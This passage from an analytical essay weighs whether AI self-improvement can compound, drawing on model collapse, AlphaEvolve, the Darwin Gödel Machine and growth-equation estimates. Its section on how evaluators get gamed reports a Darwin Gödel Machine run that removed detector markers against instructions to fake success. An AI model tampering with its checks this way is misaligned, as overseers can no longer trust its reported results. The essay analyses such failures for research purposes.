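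The loss accumulates because a word that disappears cannot come back. A word that makes up 2% of the output has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, the next model never produces it. If the loop continues long enough, only one output survives, and which one it is depends on chance.

This is a simple case of model collapse, the degradation of generative models that train repeatedly on their own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round of training includes too little fresh real data. The calculation here treats a model as a table of frequencies, whereas a real network also generalises from its examples, so the 37% is not a forecast for language models.

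### How much outside data is enough

Outside data can correct the copying errors. In Zenil and colleagues' model, each update mixes a share of the true distribution with the current model's distribution. A 10% share removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error left after many updates depends on all the shares so far. The table shows how much of the original error remains under three schedules for the share.

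| Share of outside data | After 1 update | After 9 | After 99 | After 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 99% | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the second schedule, the share at step t is 1/(t+2). It shrinks towards zero, but the error still disappears because the shares add up to infinity. In the third, the share is 1/(t+2)², and half of the error remains forever because the shares add up to only about 0.64. When the model learns from finite samples, the samples must also grow fast enough for the random errors to become small compared with the corrections.

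The first schedule also agrees with *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replace all the real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the known remedies all depend on the developer controlling the training loop, knowing which model generated the data, or having reliable labels. A company that trains on text from the open web may have none of these.

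Zenil and colleagues withdrew two stronger versions of their argument. One held that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum, which the second schedule disproves. The other held that a preference for short programs could escape the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. They now accept that the inequality still applies. Better methods can still make information usable, just as a computer can find the factors of a large number even though the number already determines them.

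### What the argument establishes

Improvement needs a criterion that the system does not generate itself. The system may propose every change and even run the tests, but something other than its current beliefs has to determine the result, such as a proof checker, a stopwatch, an experiment or the rules of a game.

A system can improve without people supplying the data or supervising the loop. A Go program can learn entirely from games against itself, because the rules decide who won. Models can also learn from text that a model has generated. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training only on the synthetic examples that passed a check worked much better than training on all of them, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset.

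This is a sound objection to the view that producing more text is enough for self-improvement, but it is weaker against the methods that AI laboratories use. AlphaProof, for example, trained on proofs that Lean had accepted. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of loop needs its own analysis once it includes tools, tests or rewards.

Zenil and colleagues also claim that open-ended improvement needs symbolic model synthesis, which a neural network could carry out itself. A separate symbolic module that only reformatted the network's assertions would not qualify. The calculations about copying show only that a loop needs outside correction, which a system could in principle get from measurements without building explicit models. Zenil and colleagues support the further claim with a more general argument that explicit models make predictions beyond the existing data, so there are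 more ways to find out that the system is wrong.

### Forty-eight hidden rules

The experiments used 11,250 simple rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. Some repeat a fixed pattern, for example, and others compute each bit from earlier ones. The researchers chose 48 of them as hidden targets. In the first experiment, each method received 16 bits from a hidden rule and had to predict the next 64.

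One method averaged the predictions of every rule on the list that fitted the 16 bits, and it got 74.8% of the bits right. A small Transformer trained to predict the next bit got 54.4%, barely better than guessing. Giving more weight to rules with shorter descriptions reduced the first method's accuracy to 65.4%, so the benefit came from having the list, and preferring simpler rules did not help on average.

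The second experiment tested self-improvement directly. Three loops each began with eight true bits and added one bit of evidence in each of 14 cycles. In the self-training loop, the new bit came from the rule the system currently favoured. In the other two, it came from the hidden rule, at a random position in one loop and at the position where the leading candidate rules disagreed most in the other.

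| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on 64 further bits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own current rule | 0.538 | 1 of 48 |
| Outside check at a random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 |
| Outside check at a chosen position | 1.000 | 48 of 48 |

All three systems agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted. By this internal measure, self-training looked as successful as the other loops, although its predictions of new bits hardly improved.

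The result was close to inevitable because identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits of information. The self-training loop had only eight true bits throughout, while the other two ended with 22. The experiment illustrates the argument clearly, but no plausible outcome could have refuted it. It also provides no evidence that symbolic models are necessary, because all three loops chose among explicit rules and one still failed.

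The searchers also had a great advantage over the Transformer in the first experiment, since their list was certain to contain the answer. A scientist with a new problem has no such list, and finding the right hypothesis may be the hardest part. The Transformer had only two layers and was trained from scratch on the same 16 bits. Unlike Lake and Baroni's transformer, it had not been trained on other problems, so its failure is weak evidence about large models.

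### Language models and the ideal predictor

A supporter of language models could reply that a good enough predictor must learn the mechanisms behind its data anyway. The theoretical version of this reply compares language models with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It uses every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ℓ. To predict what comes next, it adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation.

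Suppose the data are 01010101. A ten-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 15-bit program might print 01 four times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the method would assign a probability of 32/33, or 97%, to the next bit being 0. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes these weights as the probability that a computer fed with coin flips would print the data.

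If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of Solomonoff's method converge on the true probabilities. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no procedure can determine what every possible program will print. It is unclear whether language models approximate it.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates the weights Solomonoff induction gives to programs, and that predicting the next word approximates its method of prediction. A language model can compress a text by using shorter codes for more probable words. A text to which it assigns a probability of 1/1,024 takes about ten bits, while a better model that assigns it 1/64 needs only six. The compressed text, together with instructions for unpacking it, is a program that prints the original. Training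 that lowers the model's loss shortens this program, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight.

Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but dispute the conclusion. The program built from the language model is only one kind of program that could print the text, and its weight can grow while the others still account for most of the total. In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that the two totals are close.

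Wan and Mei leave the model out of the program's length because they build it into the computer that runs the program. The theory permits this, since changing the computer alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount. But for a large model that amount can be billions of bits, far more than the length of any ordinary text, so a guarantee that ignores it is of little use for judging how well the model will predict a particular page.

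Zenil and colleagues also tested how well 26 language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives this method 10% of the weight can never do worse than it by more than log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits in total. All 26 models exceeded that limit on their worst 24-digit sequences. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

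On longer sequences, three of the models stayed 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the simple method much less weight. Three others kept falling further behind. This is evidence against the claim that these models closely match the ideal, but the 3.32-bit limit depends on the researchers' choice to give the simple method a weight of 10%. The test also measured only how the models predict the next digit, without tools or written reasoning. It did not include the leading models of late 2026, so how they would do is unknown.

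The dispute matters less for self-improvement than it may seem. Human engineers are not Solomonoff predictors either, yet they improve computers by measuring the results of their changes. A language model can do the same if it has something reliable to measure.

### Proof as the criterion

The strictest criterion is proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected score. This rules out harmful changes as long as the machine's assumptions about the world are true and the score measures the right thing.

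Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, a system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, because such proofs are practically impossible to find for realistic systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Even a tool that seems bound to help may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Whether it helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and no one can derive that from axioms.

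Proof works better for narrower claims. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) described teams of AI agents that improve algorithms for simulating chemistry and fusion on quantum computers. The gains reached a factor of 290, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), and the agents proved in Lean that the algorithms were correct. Each proof covers a particular algorithm, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that a change to itself was good for everything it might do later.

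### AlphaEvolve and measured performance

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses measurement instead of proof to identify improvements. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and scores each new version with a program called an evaluator. High-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes.

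Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

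AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it uses to propose programs. It made an important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a real improvement by an outside criterion, the time training takes. The two percentages also imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could never save more than that.

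Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips, and that the next generation includes a circuit the system proposed. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart developed outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

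People still define what counts as success. Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explained in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that each customer has to supply a first program and an evaluator. A director at the software company JetBrains told them that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Writing the evaluator can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

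### The Darwin Gödel Machine and coding tests

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the coding agent that makes the changes. It starts with one agent, a language model with a small amount of Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies the tasks it failed, proposes a new feature for its own code, and writes it. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.

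After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included adding better editing tools and attempting a task several times, then choosing the best result. The gains carried over to models the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

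Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. A version that always modified the latest agent did worse too, because one bad change held back everything after it.

In a run of about two weeks, the system improved only the software around a fixed language model. It could not retrain the model, change the tests or alter the rules for choosing which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents that do better on coding tests are better at modifying themselves. This is reasonable, since self-modification is a coding task, but two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

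Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses agents by how well their descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring the ability to improve. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports gains for it in several domains. Both systems still need some source of scores for their agents.

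### How evaluators get gamed

A search for high scores finds whatever the evaluator rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended. The retailer Coolblue, an AlphaEvolve customer in 2026, used it to improve sales forecasts. A common measure of such forecasts adds up the size of each error, whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose a product sells nothing on three days and ten units on each of the next two. Forecasting the average, four units a day, gives a total error of 24. Forecasting zero every day gives a total error of 20, so a search could settle on a program that leaves the shop with no stock. Someone had to foresee this loophole to close it, and Coolblue's evaluator included a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low.

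A self-improving agent may also be able to interfere with the evaluator. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. A detector looked for certain markers in the agents' records. In some cases, the system removed the markers, against its instructions, and the detector then reported success.

An agent can score well by luck, even when no agent exploits a loophole. If 80 agents can each solve 20% of all tasks and each takes a test of 50 tasks, the highest score will typically be about 34%. Luck may also have inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on Polyglot. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Testing the winner on new tasks exposes this error, but only if the search never uses those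 tasks to choose later agents.

A score can also measure the wrong ability. In Zenil and colleagues' first experiment, a standard statistical method had a loss of 0.81 when predicting the next bit, while one of the rule-searching methods had a loss of 3.19. But the statistical method got only 53.8% of the later bits right, compared with 71.7% for the rule-searching method. An evaluator that looked only at the loss would have kept the system that was worse at predicting later bits.

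Having another model judge the results does not fully solve these problems. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that whether filtered training data improve a model depends partly on the filter's bias. Zenil and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to depart from the reference predictor in more similar ways than models from different families, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.29. They call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that a model may miss errors made by other models in its family.

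These problems worsen as the goal broadens. A system that keeps improving will outgrow any fixed benchmark, so its evaluators have to improve as well. If the system rewrites them, it may make them easier to satisfy without becoming more capable. Good does not address this difficulty in his argument for an intelligence explosion, because he assumes that a machine able to design better machines can also recognise them.

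A more intelligent system could evaluate designs better by choosing more informative tests. In the experiment with hidden rules, identifying the rule took an average of 5.0 cycles with chosen checks and 7.3 with random ones. A more capable AI researcher might likewise need fewer experiments to find out whether a new design works. But the experiment used the true rule to answer every check, and an AI researcher would need an equally independent source of answers about its own designs.

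## Whether improvements compound

A system that can recognise improvements can keep making them, but each one may be smaller or slower to find than the last. The fifth premise rules this out by assuming that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. Good assumed this without argument. The philosopher David Chalmers later made it explicit, and economists have since expressed it as an equation whose terms researchers can try to measure.

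### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allows that something may interrupt the sequence, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

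He argues that engineers should be able to create AI because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how the AI was created. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure soon after they get it to work, but copying a human brain more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent than the original.

The step to AI++ relies on Good's argument that better machines will design better machines. The argument works only if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

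If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right that one early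 success cannot show that returns will not diminish over dozens of generations.

Chalmers's argument applies to any ability, as long as having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. The argument therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would lead to one in science or diplomacy only if those abilities improved along with it, and Chalmers leaves open how far they would.

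### The growth equation

Many recent models of self-improvement adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

(dA/dt)/A = k E^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If it is 0.4, each doubling of A slows progress by about 24% for the same effort.

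When people do the research, E depends on how many a company hires. When AI does it, E rises with A, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with A turns the right side into k A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, so the threshold is r = 1, where r = λ/β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

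In the table, λ is 0.6, k is 0.5 a year and A starts at 1. Only β differs between the columns.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| λ − β | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Time for the first doubling | 1.49 years | 1.39 years | 1.29 years |
| Time for the second doubling | 1.71 years | 1.39 years | 1.13 years |
| A after 2 years | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| A after 5 years | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
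| A after 9 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| A after 10 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 13% less time, so infinitely many doublings would fit into exactly ten years. The three cases still look similar after two years, so only precise measurements could distinguish them that early.

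Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, because β is always above zero. The fifth premise can still hold, because it requires only that the researchers improve at least as fast as the problems get harder.

### Why infinity is not a forecast

As a warning, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that fitted accelerating growth to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An equation can describe decades of growth well and still predict something impossible, because it leaves out whatever eventually limits the growth.

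Researchers who model self-improvement generally expect such a limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches effective limits. In the right-hand column of the table, A reaches the lower figure after 9.4 years and the higher one about seven and a half months later. The level of the limit therefore has an enormous effect on the final efficiency but very little on when it is reached.

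However, covering that last stretch in seven and a half months would take 33 doublings, or about one a week. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, faults the standard equation here for treating improvement as continuous, when a new AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time needed to finish a system the "generation time". If it can never fall below some minimum, say one week, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot become infinite.

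For A to become infinite, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times could fall this way. A successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades to develop, and a better way to train a model might take months. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the agent will probably soon run out of useful changes to make.

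Ord finds a different course more plausible. At first, progress continues at the pace of human research. It then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes a fast, steady exponential, and eventually levels off near some ceiling. This could still be a technological singularity in the sense of progress too fast for people to follow. Even without acceleration, research ten times as fast as today's would fit a decade of progress into every year.

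Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. The equation describes a huge increase in the amount of AI labour, which may consist of more copies of a researcher that is no more capable than before. Those copies could presumably also work on making AI more intelligent, so the model may underestimate progress in that respect. But recent progress has depended heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance on other tasks may level off. In that case, even unlimited efficiency would not produce a system that is better than people at everything.

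### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main objection concerns β. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are soon gone and each new catch takes longer. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad takes his computing example from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but only because the industry kept spending more on research. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the decline is a property of the problem, whoever works on it.

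He is probably right about that, but the same figures also give an estimate of r. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little more than four doublings. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which gives an r of about 5. So the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is well above the threshold for an explosion. No explosion followed because more transistors did not automatically produce more chip researchers. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, which is compatible with an r above 1.

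Transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence, though, as Thorstad also points out. The leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence generally responds this weakly to computing power, even an explosion in efficiency might produce only modest gains in ability.

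Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale is obviously right. This weakens the evidence from chess but does not answer Thorstad's broader challenge. Anyone who predicts machines thousands of times more intelligent than people should say what the number measures and why a machine with that score would be so powerful.

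### Estimates for AI software

Moore's law concerns hardware, but a software explosion depends on r for software. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for five kinds of program by comparing how quickly the programs improved with how much research went into them.

| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
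| Reinforcement learning (how little experience it needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, are the only kind whose whole range is above 1. The data were best for chess, where the central estimate is below 1, but even there the researchers could not rule out that progress attracted effort rather than resulting from it. The results are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

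More recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are higher, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though it notes that the data are limited and the models are simplified. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that accounting for the role of computing power divides the effective returns by about three, putting them below 1.

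A calculation with round numbers shows why the cut is so large. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows by 60% and their computing power quadruples. If researchers account for all of the research input, r is about 2.3. If computing power instead accounts for 40% of the input, total input grows 2.3-fold a year, much faster than the number of researchers, and r falls to 1.3. A software explosion would also have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so only the other 60% of the input would grow along with AI. That reduces the effective r to 0.8.

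Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because historical data cannot settle this. Researchers and computing power grew at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. A company could instead give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve.

Ord shows that returns over a limited range, even if measured perfectly, can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because β may rise or fall later. An r of 1.5 today is evidence that progress will accelerate in the near future, but much weaker evidence that it will still be accelerating when software is a million times as efficient as it is now.

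### Experiments and computing power

The calculation with round numbers assumed that computing power always counts for 40%. In reality its importance may grow as AI researchers become plentiful and have to wait for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for this:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

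F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing power. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which is the version used for the 40% figure.

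The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing power does not, with equal weights for both.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 32 times | 330 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 24 times | 1,000 times | 320,000 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | unlimited | unlimited |

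The first column matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. With these settings, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be dramatic, but progress would slow as research effort approached its ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider it fairly implausible that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, as this condition would imply.

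To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The simplest version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion as long as r is above 1.

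A second version assumed that only experiments at nearly the scale of a company's largest models count. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though chips got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

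Both estimates rest on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run is its research computing power divided by its training computing power, so the second version holds constant the variable whose effect it is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu interpret both results with caution.

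There is also reason to doubt the formula when labour increases a millionfold. It treats labour and computing power alike, so with a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, unlimited computing power could also speed up a fixed staff by at most 32-fold. The same settings would imply that a modern data centre could make researchers who had only an abacus at most 32 times as productive. That is implausible, so the formula may be equally misleading about unlimited labour.

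Another reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and run twice as many experiments of a given size, so neither input holds the other back. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because companies use efficiency gains to build larger models, and testing ideas on those models takes correspondingly more computation. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can learn enough from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this does not remove the bottleneck, but AI researchers might remove it if they kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

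### People, factories and data

Some research tasks may continue to need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and does not include limits on computing power. In this model, better technology makes AI labour more plentiful and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

The second effect limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still had to do 10% of the work and no other task could make up for it, research would go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other 90% instantly. If the human share fell to 5%, the limit would rise to 20 times. Thorstad makes the same calculation for an algorithm in which one part cannot run any faster. Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, so a million copies of an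 AI researcher with the same abilities would not be enough.

The time it takes to build factories and power stations also limits how fast hardware can improve. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mining, construction and large amounts of energy, and that nobody can make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. A software explosion would use existing chips, so it would not have to wait for new hardware. But it would stop at the limits of those chips unless the improved AI also helped build new ones faster.

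Data can cause delays even when computing power is plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and computing power for training among the factors that could weaken the link between better algorithms and more capable AI. Ord adds that existing data lack much of what people know but do not put into words. A system that needs results from a clinical trial or from robots working in real homes will not get them much sooner by thinking faster. Mathematics and programming have few delays of this kind, so self-improvement could go further there than elsewhere.

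### What a hybrid design would change

A hybrid might need less data, check its work with less compute or search more efficiently. Any of these would help, but an explosion depends on whether they change r or only raise A.

Consider data first. Jiayuan Mao's hybrid for answering questions about scenes needed a tenth as many examples as a purely neural system. Suppose a hybrid design made AI research in general ten times as efficient, but only once. In the growth equation, A would start at 10 instead of 1, with these results:

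| | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gain | A is 32 after 10 years | A is 148 after 10 years | A is infinite after 10 years |
| With the gain | A is 115 after 10 years | A is 1,484 after 10 years | A is infinite after 6.3 years |

If r is above 1, the gain brings the explosion forward by almost four years. If r is below 1, there is still no explosion, and the tenfold lead shrinks to less than fourfold within ten years. The gain does not change r in either case. Goertzel expects that a human-level system could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, which would be a gain of this kind. It would be valuable, but it would not show that the next rewrite could achieve as much.

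Checking results with less computing power could raise r if it made research depend less on large experiments. In the version of the formula with σ = 1, if λ/β is 1.5 and computing power accounts for 40% of research input, the effective r is 60% of 1.5, or 0.9. If symbolic checkers replaced enough experiments to reduce that share to 20%, the effective r would be 1.2, which is above the threshold. Cutting the computing power needed for every experiment to a tenth would not raise r, because it would only multiply the pace of research by a constant.

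Whether improvements compound depends on how much AI research a checker can verify. Proofs and short tests work for faster algorithms, but no one can prove that a new training method will produce a more capable model. The same difficulty has prevented a useful Gödel machine. Developers have to train a model and test it, which is the kind of experiment that uses the most computing power.

Better search could lower β. Suppose each doubling of A requires a program one step longer than the last, with 20 possible operations at every step. An unguided search then needs 20 times as much effort for each doubling, so β is about 4.3 and, with λ at 1, r is only 0.23. If a learned guide gives the correct operation a probability of one half at every step, each extra step only doubles the effort, so β falls to 1 and r rises to 1. The hybrid then slows the growth in difficulty, which matters far more in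 the long run than a fixed saving in effort.

The word "always" is the weak point, because a guide learns from problems that the system has already solved, and each improvement takes the system further from them. If the guide's advice gets worse, β rises again. DreamCoder, with its growing library, avoided this for a while on a small scale, on problems that people had chosen. Other hybrids could have a higher β than networks alone. DPNL, for instance, needed 13 to 16 times as much reasoning for each extra digit in an addition problem.

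The estimates from existing software do not show an advantage for either symbolic or learned components. SAT solvers and linear programming are both symbolic, but the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, while the range for linear programming starts at 0.25, lower than any other. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning, which rely on learning, overlap with both. The chess engine Stockfish became a hybrid in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to its search, and the estimate for chess is just below 1.

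## How much AI research AI now does, and whether progress is speeding up

Evidence from past software projects does not settle whether improvements to AI compound. AI now does some AI research, so researchers can also look for compounding directly. If a runaway loop had started, AI would be doing a growing share of the research, and progress would be speeding up by more than added computing power and staff could explain. The same signs could appear without a runaway if, for example, good coding agents doubled a company's pace once but the pace did not keep rising.

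### AI's share of the work

Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Writing code is only part of research, however. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of one hour of writing code and seven hours of choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, the day's work would still take seven hours, so research would go only 14% faster.

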